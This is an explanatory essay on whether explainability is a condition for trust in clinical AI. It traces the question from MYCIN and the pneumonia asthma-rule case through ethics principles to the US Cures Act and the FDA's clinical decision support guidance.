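# Explainability as a condition for trust in clinical AI, and the case against it

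## What the view claims

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses data from many earlier patients to estimate things such as a new patient's diagnosis or risk of a complication. Most of it advises clinicians, who remain responsible for the decision. Many of these systems reach their estimates by calculations that no person can follow. For years, writers in medicine, ethics, law and computer science have disagreed about what a clinician needs to know before acting on the result. The prevailing view is that clinicians can trust a system, and make good decisions with it, if its predictions are valid and the clinicians correctly interpret an explanation of each output.

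Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough and a mild fever. An AI tool analyzes her chest X-ray, reports an 80% probability of pneumonia and highlights part of her left lung in red on the image. Her doctor must decide whether to start antibiotics.

The 80% is the prediction about this patient, which later tests may confirm or refute. The shading is the explanation, which is information that comes with an output and is meant to show why the system produced it. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) describe a colored map of this kind as the prototypical explanation in clinical AI in their review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*.

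The model behind such a tool is usually a neural network, whose output can depend on millions of numerical weights. It is a black box because its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even if nothing about it is secret. As Blackman and Veerapen point out, someone could in principle write down every step of the calculation, but the account would be too long and complicated for anyone to understand. The red shading therefore comes from a separate method that runs after the network has given its answer, which makes the shading a post-hoc explanation.

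An inherently interpretable model needs no such addition, because a person can follow its own calculation. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, give decision trees and linear regression as examples. Another would be a pneumonia score that adds points for age, temperature and breathing rate, since the doctor can redo the sum and see which item raised it. Such models are harder to build for images, and *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) noted that a substantial proportion of the AI devices American regulators had cleared by then were black boxes. Requiring an explanation for those devices in practice means requiring a post-hoc one.

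A system is explainable if people can account for its outputs in terms its users understand. "Interpretability" often means the same thing, though some authors, including Abgrall and colleagues, reserve it for models that are simple by design. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes knowing how a system reaches its conclusions in general from knowing which features mattered for one patient. Doctors have the general kind of knowledge about most laboratory tests, but the prevailing view requires the individual kind as well for clinical AI.

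### The chain of claims

Put in terms of the X-ray, the view is a chain of five claims:

1. The prediction is valid. Among patients to whom the tool gives a figure of 80%, about 80 in 100 do have pneumonia.
2. The explanation shows why the model made the prediction. The shaded region really is what drove the figure up.
3. The doctor reads the explanation correctly.
4. As a result, she accepts the tool's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.
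5. Her decision is then a good one, and her trust in the tool is warranted.

Amann and colleagues give the fullest defense of this reasoning. They argue that an explanation lets clinicians see how different factors contributed to a recommendation, compare those factors with their own experience, and then make an informed choice about whether to rely on the recommendation. Clinicians will find false positives and false negatives more easily, and their trust in the system may grow.

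Any of the five claims can fail while the others hold, and they call for different evidence. Validation checks whether the predictions are valid by testing them against known outcomes in patients the model was not trained on. Where those patients come from matters a good deal. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that was very good at identifying high-risk patients from their X-rays, but whose performance collapsed on images from other hospitals. The model had learned to detect traces of the particular X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its high-risk intensive care patients, and had learned nothing clinically useful.

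Researchers have to test the shading's fidelity, or how closely it matches what the model actually computed, because accuracy figures don't measure this. One simple check is to blank out the red region and run the model again. If the figure stays close to 80%, the shading does not accurately show what the model relied on. Even a faithful map is incomplete because, as Abgrall and colleagues observe, it shows where in the image the important information was but not what it was.

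Researchers need to test separately whether the doctor understands the explanation. She could easily mistake the red area for the outline of an infection, when it shows only which pixels influenced the tool's output. To check, researchers can ask clinicians to use the explanation to predict how the output would change if the image were different. A doctor who understands the shading should predict this better than one who has not seen it.

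To test whether doctors accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, an experiment has to show them both. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study, did this with 50 general practitioners who assessed skin lesions before and after receiving made-up AI advice. When the advice was right, their correct diagnoses of everyday cases rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. Wrong advice lowered correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. A trial with only right advice would have looked like a clear success. To show that an explanation helps, researchers would also have to compare doctors who see it with doctors who see the same outputs without it. The explanation would have to widen the gap between how often doctors accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If acceptance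 of both rises together, the explanation has only made the tool more persuasive.

For the decision itself, *Artificial intelligence as decision support for adolescent depression and anxiety* (2026), a review of a different clinical field, sets the minimum standard as a change in a decision that improves safety, access to care, functioning or symptoms. Predicting an outcome does not meet that standard. *Beyond Automation* (2026) makes a related point with a hypothetical child who has complex heart disease and takes several medicines, one of which a tool flags as a likely cause of harm. Even a statistically reliable prediction may leave open whether to change the drug. The 80% likewise does not account for how badly this patient would tolerate the antibiotic, or what she wants from treatment. Evidence about the decision has to come from patient outcomes, and it is the most expensive kind to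 collect.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the literature uses "trust" for several different things. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) adapts a useful starting definition from sociology, in which one party trusts another if it believes the other will act in its interest and accepts being vulnerable to the other's actions. Trust therefore requires some risk. Jacovi and Miller add that trust in an AI system is always trust that a particular commitment, which they call a contract, will hold, and that it depends on context. A doctor may trust an X-ray tool to detect pneumonia in adults without trusting it with children, or with the privacy of the images.

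Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance means acting on a system's output. If hospital rules require the doctor to treat every patient who scores above 75%, she relies on the tool even if she thinks it is worthless. She may also trust the tool without relying on it, for instance because a lab result has already settled the diagnosis.

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose a tool gives the right answer on 90 of 100 X-rays. A doctor who always follows it is right 90 times. A more skeptical doctor who catches all ten errors but also overrules 15 correct answers is right only 85 times. The first doctor over-relies and the second under-relies, and in this example under-reliance does patients more harm. Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Designing for Complementarity* that the accuracy of a decision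 support system is not the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. One well-known source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment.

Warranted trust is trust in a system that deserves it, held because of evidence that it does. Two doctors might both start antibiotics because of the tool's 80% figure, for a patient who does have pneumonia. One had studied how the tool performed on last year's patients in the same department, while the other liked the look of the shading. Both made the correct decision, but only the first doctor's trust was warranted. A survey of how much they trust the tool would miss this difference, which is a reason for caution about any finding that explanations "increase trust".

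Jacovi and Miller describe how an explanation could produce warranted trust. They imagine a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose the X-ray tool is right on 80 of 100 images of standing patients but on only 20 of 100 images of patients lying in bed. If an explanation reveals this pattern, the doctor can use the tool for the first group and ignore it for the second. She then has good grounds for trusting it some of the time, even though the model has not improved. On this account, trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its likely successes from its likely failures. Jacovi and Miller note that well-calibrated probabilities can have the same effect. In the X-ray example, a table of results by patient position would be enough.

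### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

The view also comes in different strengths. An author may hold that explanation is necessary for trust, so that clinicians cannot or should not trust a system without it. An author may also hold that explanation is sufficient, so that a clinician with a good explanation needs nothing more. The mildest claim is only that explanations help.

Amann and colleagues call explainability "a necessary requirement" and an ethical prerequisite for systems that support critical medical decisions. They argue that validation is not enough, because medical data are imperfect and even a well-tested system will make errors that a physician has to catch. They would accept performance alone only where nobody can provide an explanation. However, when they discuss clinical practice, they write that explanations "can" assist clinicians and "can" strengthen trust, which supports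 the claim that explanations help but not that they are necessary. They also concede that explanations will mostly expose systematic errors, such as those caused by training data that leave out a group of patients. Random errors are much harder to identify and will probably go unnoticed whenever the tool and the physician agree.

Hardly anyone says outright that explanation is sufficient for trust, and the prevailing view also requires valid predictions. Abgrall and colleagues reject both strong versions of the view, arguing that explainability is neither fully sufficient nor strictly indispensable for clinicians to accept AI systems. They add that trust also depends on reliability, safety, fairness and auditability. Rubegni and colleagues describe a milder version, the "explainability thesis", which holds that explainability is a suitable means of fostering trust in an opaque system and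 so making it more acceptable.

Each version of the claim has to be tested against different evidence. A single opaque tool that clinicians trust on good grounds would refute the claim that explainability is necessary for trust, and a single well-explained tool that misleads careful clinicians would refute the claim that it is sufficient. Whether explanations help is a question about averages, and the answer may well differ between an X-ray reader and a drug-dosing tool. The evidence also depends on whether an author means that doctors will not trust a black box or that they should not. Surveys and sales figures could test the first claim, which is a prediction about behavior, but no survey can settle the second, because it is about whether doctors have good reasons for trust.

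### How far the view prevails

Blackman and Veerapen set out to map the arguments on both sides. On May 1, 2024 they searched six databases covering medicine, technology and philosophy, with no limit on publication date, for peer-reviewed work in English on whether clinical AI has to be explainable. A paper qualified only if it argued for its position; listing the advantages of explainability was not enough. Thirty-four publications from 25 journals passed, spanning six years. The two authors coded them line by line and sorted the arguments into nine themes:

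- whether theory or empirical testing comes first
- performance and error
- patient autonomy and informed consent
- justice
- trust
- due diligence and liability
- legal statute
- whether explainability is achievable at all
- scientific discovery

They also recorded each publication as for or against the necessity of explainability and kept a running tally by date. They found neither a consensus nor a trend. They conclude that the arguments so far do not show that explainability is necessary when a clinician remains involved in the decision, but they find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling.

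*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024), an earlier review of 44 papers published since 2016, leans further against the view that explainability is necessary. Seventeen of the papers treated explainability as a requirement and 27 did not, though ten of the 27 said that it could become one in some contexts. The two reviews cover some of the same papers, so their counts are not independent. Both count published arguments, which are a poor guide to what clinicians or regulators believe. Some of the disagreement may be about wording. Freyer and colleagues allow that there could be more agreement than their numbers imply if "transparency" about a system's data and testing means much the same as explainability.

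The word "prevailing" therefore suits what many people assume, but not the conclusions of people who have argued the question in print. Rubegni and colleagues, who want to move beyond the explainability thesis, report that many computer scientists and clinicians hold it. Part of the thesis also appears in ordinary clinical writing. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric nephrology* (2026), a review for kidney specialists, makes clinicians responsible for interpreting outputs by judging whether each one is plausible and fits the individual patient, but it does not claim that they need an explanation to do this.

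Critics have written many of the clearest statements of the view. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021), for example, sets out the argument that explainable AI will win the trust of the health-care workforce. Readers who know the view only from its critics may see a neater version than its supporters would accept. Its current defenders include Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), who revisit the criticisms of explanation techniques in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. But few authors defend all five claims. Of the 17 papers that Freyer and colleagues counted in favor of a requirement, three accept only models that are explainable by design, which would rule out the red shading on the X-ray as an adequate explanation. The step from explanation to trust gets the least attention. Jacovi and Miller remark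 that papers on explainable AI often name trust as a main motivation but seldom explain how the explanations are supposed to produce it.

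## How explanation became a condition for trust, from expert systems to deep learning

Researchers who built medical software wanted it to explain its advice long before deep learning existed. The best-known early example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to help doctors identify bacterial infections and choose antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, which means it stored medical knowledge from specialists as if-then rules.

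### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

One of the rules is roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, which is how strongly the experts would believe the conclusion if both conditions definitely held, not a frequency measured in patients.

MYCIN worked backward from a goal. To identify an organism, it found the rules that could establish the identity, then got the information they required by applying further rules or asking the doctor. It recorded each step in a "history tree", with each goal below the larger goal it served, and drew its explanations directly from this record. The doctor could type WHY to make the program move up the tree and show the purpose of a question, or HOW to make it move down and show how it had reached a conclusion.

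In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print part of a MYCIN consultation about an organism from a blood culture. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints Rule 037, the rule that needs the answer. The organism already meets three of the rule's conditions because it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection also began outside the hospital, the rule concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints the rule one level up, Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism.

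She then asks HOW the program determined whether the organism needs oxygen. It replies that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for an organism that can live with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that cannot tolerate it. When she asks HOW it determined the gram stain, it answers that she entered the result herself in reply to question 11.

MYCIN's rules were easy to translate into English because the programmers had built them all from a library of 60 standard parts, each with a template for translation. More importantly, MYCIN's design meant that an explanation could hardly misdescribe the calculation, since the program displayed the rule it had just used. With the red shading on an X-ray, researchers have to test whether the explanation reflects the calculation.

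But MYCIN's explanations, even when faithful, were not always useful. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes two problems behind the program's poorer answers. MYCIN had no record of why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions, so a doctor who didn't already know why it matters where an infection began would not have learned it from Rule 037. Some simple questions could also mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come earlier in the conversation, and MYCIN could not tell which was meant.

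Explanation had entered the project almost by accident. Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's original developer, had added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code to help him find bugs. At a weekly meeting, the group realized that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. In 1973 Anthony Gorry, who worked on a program for acute kidney failure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published an essay that encouraged them to go further. His group's program made good decisions, but he argued that experts could use and improve such a program only if it gave its reasons in terms a physician understood, so that they could correct a faulty step. Nobody had yet asked physicians whether they needed explanations to accept such a program, but the MYCIN team recalled in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that the need "seemed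 immediately intuitive".

### What physicians wanted in 1981

For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe sent a questionnaire to two groups of physicians. They received 85 replies from doctors who had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and 61 from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors. The 146 respondents rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The table gives seven of the statements.

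| A computer consultant should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

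Explanation ranked first of the 15. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. This prediction about physicians' behavior is an early form of the claim that explanation is necessary for trust.

The ratings don't quite support it. The list had no statement that a program should be as accurate as a specialist or should have been tested on patients. The only statements about accuracy were about perfection, and a doctor who rates perfection as unimportant may still care a great deal about accuracy. Respondents also didn't have to choose between an accurate program without explanations and a less accurate one with them. Nearly half had no experience with computers, so many of them were rating something they could only imagine.

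The sample was also narrow. Teach and Shortliffe admit in a footnote that they can't generalize with certainty to the country's physicians, although in their recommendations they see no reason to expect a very different result from a national survey. The survey does show that a group of doctors, many already interested in medical computing, said they wanted reasons along with advice.

### The Greek Oracle

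By 1990 few doctors were using diagnostic expert systems, with or without explanations. Miller and Masarie (1990) offered a different account of why in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. They had worked on INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for internal medicine that dated from the early 1970s. They had come to believe that early developers, themselves included, had contributed to doctors' lack of interest by building systems around an overambitious model of how a computer should support diagnosis. In this "Greek Oracle" model, the physician gives the machine the findings and receives its answer.

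Their successor program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), reflected the change of mind. According to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, the redesign was meant to replace the oracle with a much more interactive approach that gave the user control.

The objection applies equally whether or not the oracle gives reasons. A doctor using MYCIN could question any step, but the program still chose the questions and produced the conclusion, while she supplied facts and judged the result. Teach and Shortliffe had thought that physicians wanted something as close as possible to a human consultant. Miller and Masarie doubted that a consultant who takes over the case was the right model. Their two-page opinion piece, based on experience with their own programs, can't establish which view was correct, but it shows that some developers disputed the picture of the clinician as someone who reads outputs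 almost from the start.

### The asthma rule

In the 1990s interest moved from rules that experts wrote to models that computers learned from patient records. One project from that decade became a standard example in favor of explanation. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to know which patients with pneumonia could safely stay at home. Treating them there would save money, and most patients with mild pneumonia would be more comfortable.

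In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults who had been in 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Each model used information that a doctor would have early on, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma.

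One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that finds if-then rules in the records automatically. Labeling a patient who then died as low-risk is a much worse mistake than labeling a survivor as high-risk, so the researchers weighted it more heavily (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). The clinicians on the project wanted no more than about 1% of the "low risk" patients to die. With the first mistake weighted 30 times as heavily as the second, the program labeled 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died, which met the target.

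The best-known part of the story comes from Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who had worked on the study. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported that on one of the project's datasets the rule learner had found that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) added in a lecture that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A program that used the rule to decide who could go home would have sent asthmatic patients away without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

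The neural network never produced a rule that anyone could read, but it was the most accurate model, by a margin that depends on the dataset and the measure. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. On one dataset the network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up weighted factors. On the 14,199 patients its lead was only about 0.02.

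Cooper and colleagues measured how many of the patients a model predicted would survive had died, which is closer to the actual decision. All eight models had error rates within 1% of one another when they classified anywhere from 10% to 60% of patients as survivors.

The team decided not to use the network on patients and chose logistic regression instead. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they worried about problems they hadn't found. Pregnant women with pneumonia may also get intensive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody could look inside it to check.

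Caruana and colleagues went back to the same data in 2015 with a kind of model that people can read. It gives each feature its own curve, and a patient's total score is a simple sum:

score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(heart rate) + ... + a few terms for pairs of features

The standard formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of death. A baseline score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. For a patient of 86, the age curve adds 0.35 to the score, which by itself raises the risk to about 14%. Because the score is only a sum of such parts, a doctor can look at each curve separately and see everything the model does with that feature.

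This model scored an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best opaque method tested. It learned the same asthma pattern, now visible as a term that lowered the risk score. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. An expert could delete any of these terms or redraw its curve by hand. Redrawing a curve correctly is harder, because the records contain no group of asthmatic patients who stayed at home, so the risk for such patients is unknown.

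### What the pneumonia case proves

The case shows that a model can predict accurately and still be dangerous to use in deciding treatment. The models learned which patients died *given the care that hospitals provided*, but the decision was whether to withhold some of that care. Testing on the 4,352 patients could not expose the problem because they came from the same hospitals and had received the same treatment, so "low risk" was correct for the asthmatic patients among them. The error was noticed only because one of the models was readable and the people reading it knew some medicine.

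The asthma case is much weaker evidence against black boxes as such. The logistic regression model the team chose had also learned the asthma pattern. The researchers could correct that model by changing one number, which is a real advantage, but the flaw came from the data. Nobody confirmed that the network had learned the pattern. Caruana and colleagues infer that it must have, which is plausible since several simpler models did.

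Someone could also have foreseen the general problem without reading any model. Ambrosino and colleagues warned in 1995 that their records covered only hospital patients. Using any model trained on those records, they wrote, meant assuming that patients classified as low-risk would do no worse at home. They planned to check this assumption against another study that included outpatients. But they didn't mention asthma, and a general warning is less useful to a doctor than a specific rule that is obviously wrong.

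Reading the rule learner's rules did not reveal every problem with the old network. In the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the speakers say they believe the network had also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. The rule learner had no rules about either condition, so the researchers of the 1990s had no reason to suspect these patterns.

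Researchers found the asthma rule while examining a whole model, before any patient depended on it. That is the most important detail for the prevailing view, which concerns a clinician who reads an explanation of one output during a working day. She might also have caught the error if she had seen that a patient's asthma counted in favor of sending him home. But the case doesn't show that she would have, and it provides no evidence about post-hoc explanations.

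The readable 2015 model was also at least as accurate as the opaque models it was compared with, so the case is not evidence that hospitals must give up accuracy to get a readable model. Not all of the original researchers concluded that readability should come first. Cooper (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, still called for models with the highest possible predictive performance.

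A second experiment in the 2015 paper shows a limit of readable models. Caruana and colleagues trained the same kind of model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to the hospital within 30 days of leaving. It was as accurate as the best opaque model, but it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study. They therefore sorted the terms for each patient and showed the six that raised the risk most. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of readmission, mainly because of frequent earlier inpatient stays. They stress that the list shows which factors are associated with readmission, not what causes it. The doctor still has to work out why those factors go along with readmission.

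### From a wish to a stated condition

Deep learning made explanation harder. A deep neural network learns which patterns in an image or a record to use, so it contains no rule to print and no curve labeled "asthma". MYCIN's explanations had taken almost no extra work to produce, but a deep network's require a post-hoc method. People began to ask whether hospitals should use a network without an explanation.

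Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, noted that hospital doctors already used simple early-warning scores without asking for a separate explanation, since anyone could see the rules behind them. Doctors were less willing to trust tools based on machine learning. To find out what would make such tools acceptable, the researchers interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were still in training.

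Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included an imaginary case. The intensive care doctors imagined an alarm warning of imminent cardiac arrest when they had no such concern about the patient. The emergency doctors imagined a tool giving a high-risk score to a patient who looked generally well. Such cases are a good test of what an explanation is for, because a doctor who already agrees with the tool has little need of one.

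The clinicians saw explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which facts about the patient had driven a prediction, so they could compare them with their own judgment. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was and what information the model had left out, such as part of the patient's history. They liked seeing examples of similar past patients, a kind of explanation popular among computer scientists, for working out a diagnosis but not for urgent decisions. Most of these requests concern a single output, though a list of what the model leaves out could be written once for everyone.

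The ten clinicians didn't ask for perfect accuracy and would accept a weaker model if they understood why it fell short. Their continued use of a tool depended most on whether it kept proving right about their own patients. All ten said they wanted predictions to fit their expectations and what they saw in the patient. That is understandable, but it could be a poor guide, because a tool adds most when it is right and the doctor is wrong, and its prediction then won't fit her expectations.

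Like Teach and Shortliffe's survey, this was a study of what doctors said about imagined tools. The researchers assumed from the start that explainability helps build trust, and they chose participants who already knew about machine learning. Tonekaboni and colleagues call the work an exploratory pilot. It shows designers what to offer, but not whether clinicians will make better decisions with it. Later interviews have added to the list of wishes.

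Meanwhile, ethicists were turning the wish for explanation into a principle. Medical ethics had long relied on four principles set out by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues published *AI4People*, a framework for AI in society generally, which adopted these four and added a fifth, explicability. It holds that people should be able to understand how a system works and find out who is responsible for the way it works. Blackman and Veerapen found that Floridi's proposal had become a reference point for defenders of explainability in medicine, while their opponents most often looked to the philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy first.

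The European Commission's expert group on AI made explicability one of four principles in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and called it crucial to users' trust. But the group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model gave a particular output. For these black boxes, it allowed other measures, such as audits and clear communication about what a system can do. It required more explicability where an error could cause more harm.

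In 2020 Amann and colleagues argued for requiring explainability in clinical software, partly on the basis of the four principles of medical ethics, and warned that omitting it would threaten core ethical values in medicine. In 2021 the World Health Organization published guidance on AI for health that made transparency, explainability and intelligibility one of six principles. It asked for systems to be explainable "to the extent possible" and in a way that suits the person receiving the explanation.

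Explanation became a stated condition for trust within about three years, though a looser one than people sometimes suppose. Both the European group and the World Health Organization allowed for systems that nobody can fully explain. Only Amann and colleagues came close to requiring an explanation of each output. All four texts argue from principles, and none tested whether clinicians decide better when the condition is met.

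### Four arguments for the condition

Four main arguments support requiring explanations. Critics have replied to each, often by saying that thorough testing would serve the same purpose, but they sometimes underestimate how strong the arguments are.

The first is that explanations help clinicians catch errors. Validation measures how often a tool is right on average, but a doctor has to decide about one patient, and she usually has information about that patient that the model lacks. Suppose the red shading on the 70-year-old woman's X-ray falls on a scar from an operation that the doctor knows about. The doctor then has a specific reason to doubt the 80%. With the number alone, she could rely only on her general opinion of the tool. Explanations are worth having if they expose some errors that she would otherwise miss, without leading her to reject too many correct answers.

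Supporters add that good test results may not carry over to another hospital, as happened with the Mount Sinai model. One author whom Blackman and Veerapen quote notes that the results of drug trials are thought to carry over better, and gives the example of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. The model had outperformed specialists, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand left it unable to grade many images. A strange explanation could warn a doctor as early as the first patient, before enough outcomes have been recorded for statistics to reveal a drop in accuracy.

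The second argument concerns bias, meaning errors that fall systematically on one group of patients. Comparing a tool's accuracy between groups will find many of these errors, but only if the recorded outcomes are a fair standard. If the records reflect unequal care, a model that reproduces them will look accurate. One pattern in Caruana and colleagues' readable model shows how this could happen. The model gave a lower risk to patients who had no result for a common kidney test, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. If doctors also ordered it less often for some group of patients who were just as ill, the missing results would make that group's risk look lower than it was.

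The other pattern is a sudden rise in risk at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether it was an accident of the data or a sign that doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They could raise the question because the rise was visible on a curve, and an overall accuracy figure would not have shown it. On this argument, explanation matters to justice because people can object to unfair reasoning only if they can find out what it was.

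The third argument is about informed consent. A patient accepts a risk of side effects, but she also agrees to a course of action that a doctor recommends for certain reasons, and she may want to dispute those reasons. If the woman with the cough learns that the tool's estimate depended partly on a record of heavy smoking, she can point out that the record is wrong. If a tool advises against surgery mostly because of her age, she can say that she cares more about walking again than about living longer. She can do neither if all anyone can tell her is that the model is usually right. Blackman and Veerapen describe the disagreement as one about what a patient has to understand: the process behind a recommendation, or its likely benefits and harms. Supporters of explainability hold that respect for autonomy requires the patient to understand at least some of the process.

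The last and oldest argument concerns professional responsibility. The MYCIN team argued in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that physicians are morally and legally responsible for the consequences of their actions, so they have to understand why a consultant's advice is appropriate before they act on it. A doctor cannot answer a patient's family or a colleague with "the program said so." The clinicians in Toronto made much the same point when they described explanation as a way to justify their decisions.

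An obvious reply is that doctors prescribe many drugs, including lithium, without knowing how they work. Another writer in Blackman and Veerapen's review rejects the comparison. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know what it does in the brain, but she knows which facts about her patient led her to choose it. She can also decide against it if the patient differs too much from the people in the trials. With a black box, she can't see how those facts were weighed, yet she still signs the prescription. Legislators and regulators have since had to decide how much of that weighing a clinician must be able to review.

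## What the law asks clinicians to be able to review, 2016 to 2026

In December 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which narrowed the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and the makers of many of them must get its permission before selling them. Under the Act, some software that advises health professionals is not a device, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

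### The four criteria

Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of the Act's criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
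4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

The fourth criterion follows the reasoning of the prevailing view, but a program that fails it can still be sold under FDA oversight.

The X-ray tool from the earlier example fails the first criterion because it analyzes an image, and better red shading would not change that. The FDA would have to assess it as a device, and the agency has cleared many black-box devices. The Act lets the clinician's review replace the agency's for some programs that work from written records, but it does not require clinical AI to be explainable.

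### How the FDA reads the fourth criterion

The FDA published guidance on the four criteria in September 2022 and revised it on January 6, 2026. A corrected version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), replaced that revision on January 29, and the FDA lists it as final. The guidance is not binding, so a maker may meet the Act's criteria in another way.

The main change is to the third criterion. In 2022 the FDA treated a program as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. One of its examples predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the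 FDA would still regulate it. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), concluded that the revision was not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers provide four kinds of information:

- the program's purpose, and its intended users and patients
- the medical information it needs, and how good that information has to be
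- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, including the data and the study results
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any data that were missing or unexpected

A maker can write the first three before the program is used on any patient, and only the fourth changes with each output. The FDA lists machine learning among the methods a program may use, so it does not exclude opaque models outright. It adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the program applied its logic to the patient. A deep neural network could usually show this only through a post-hoc explanation, and the guidance sets no test of whether such an explanation is faithful.

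### A program that passes and one that fails

One of the FDA's examples of software that passes is for the care of patients with kidney failure. It takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the medical record and lists the treatments that practice guidelines recommend. It meets the first two criteria because finished laboratory results count as medical information, and the third because it gives the doctor a list of options to consider.

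The program meets the fourth criterion because the doctor can check its work. It identifies the guidelines and patient data it used, shows how the patient matches the conditions for each treatment, and flags any expected item missing from the record. The decision isn't urgent, so she has time to read all this and could use the guidelines to produce the same list herself.

The failing example suggests follow-up options after a woman's yearly mammogram. The program reads the radiologist's report, not the image, so it passes the first criterion. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarizes how well it performed against later cancer findings. The labeling states the program's purpose and its intended users and patients, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, for three reasons:

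- The doctor cannot tell which information from the record or the report the program considered.
- She cannot tell whether the test data were independent of the training data, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity. She therefore can't judge whether the results apply to her patients.
- She cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendations.

A better manual could fix the second problem and probably the first. The third comes closest to requiring an explanation of each output. The FDA gives the three reasons together and does not say whether a maker who fixed the first two would pass.

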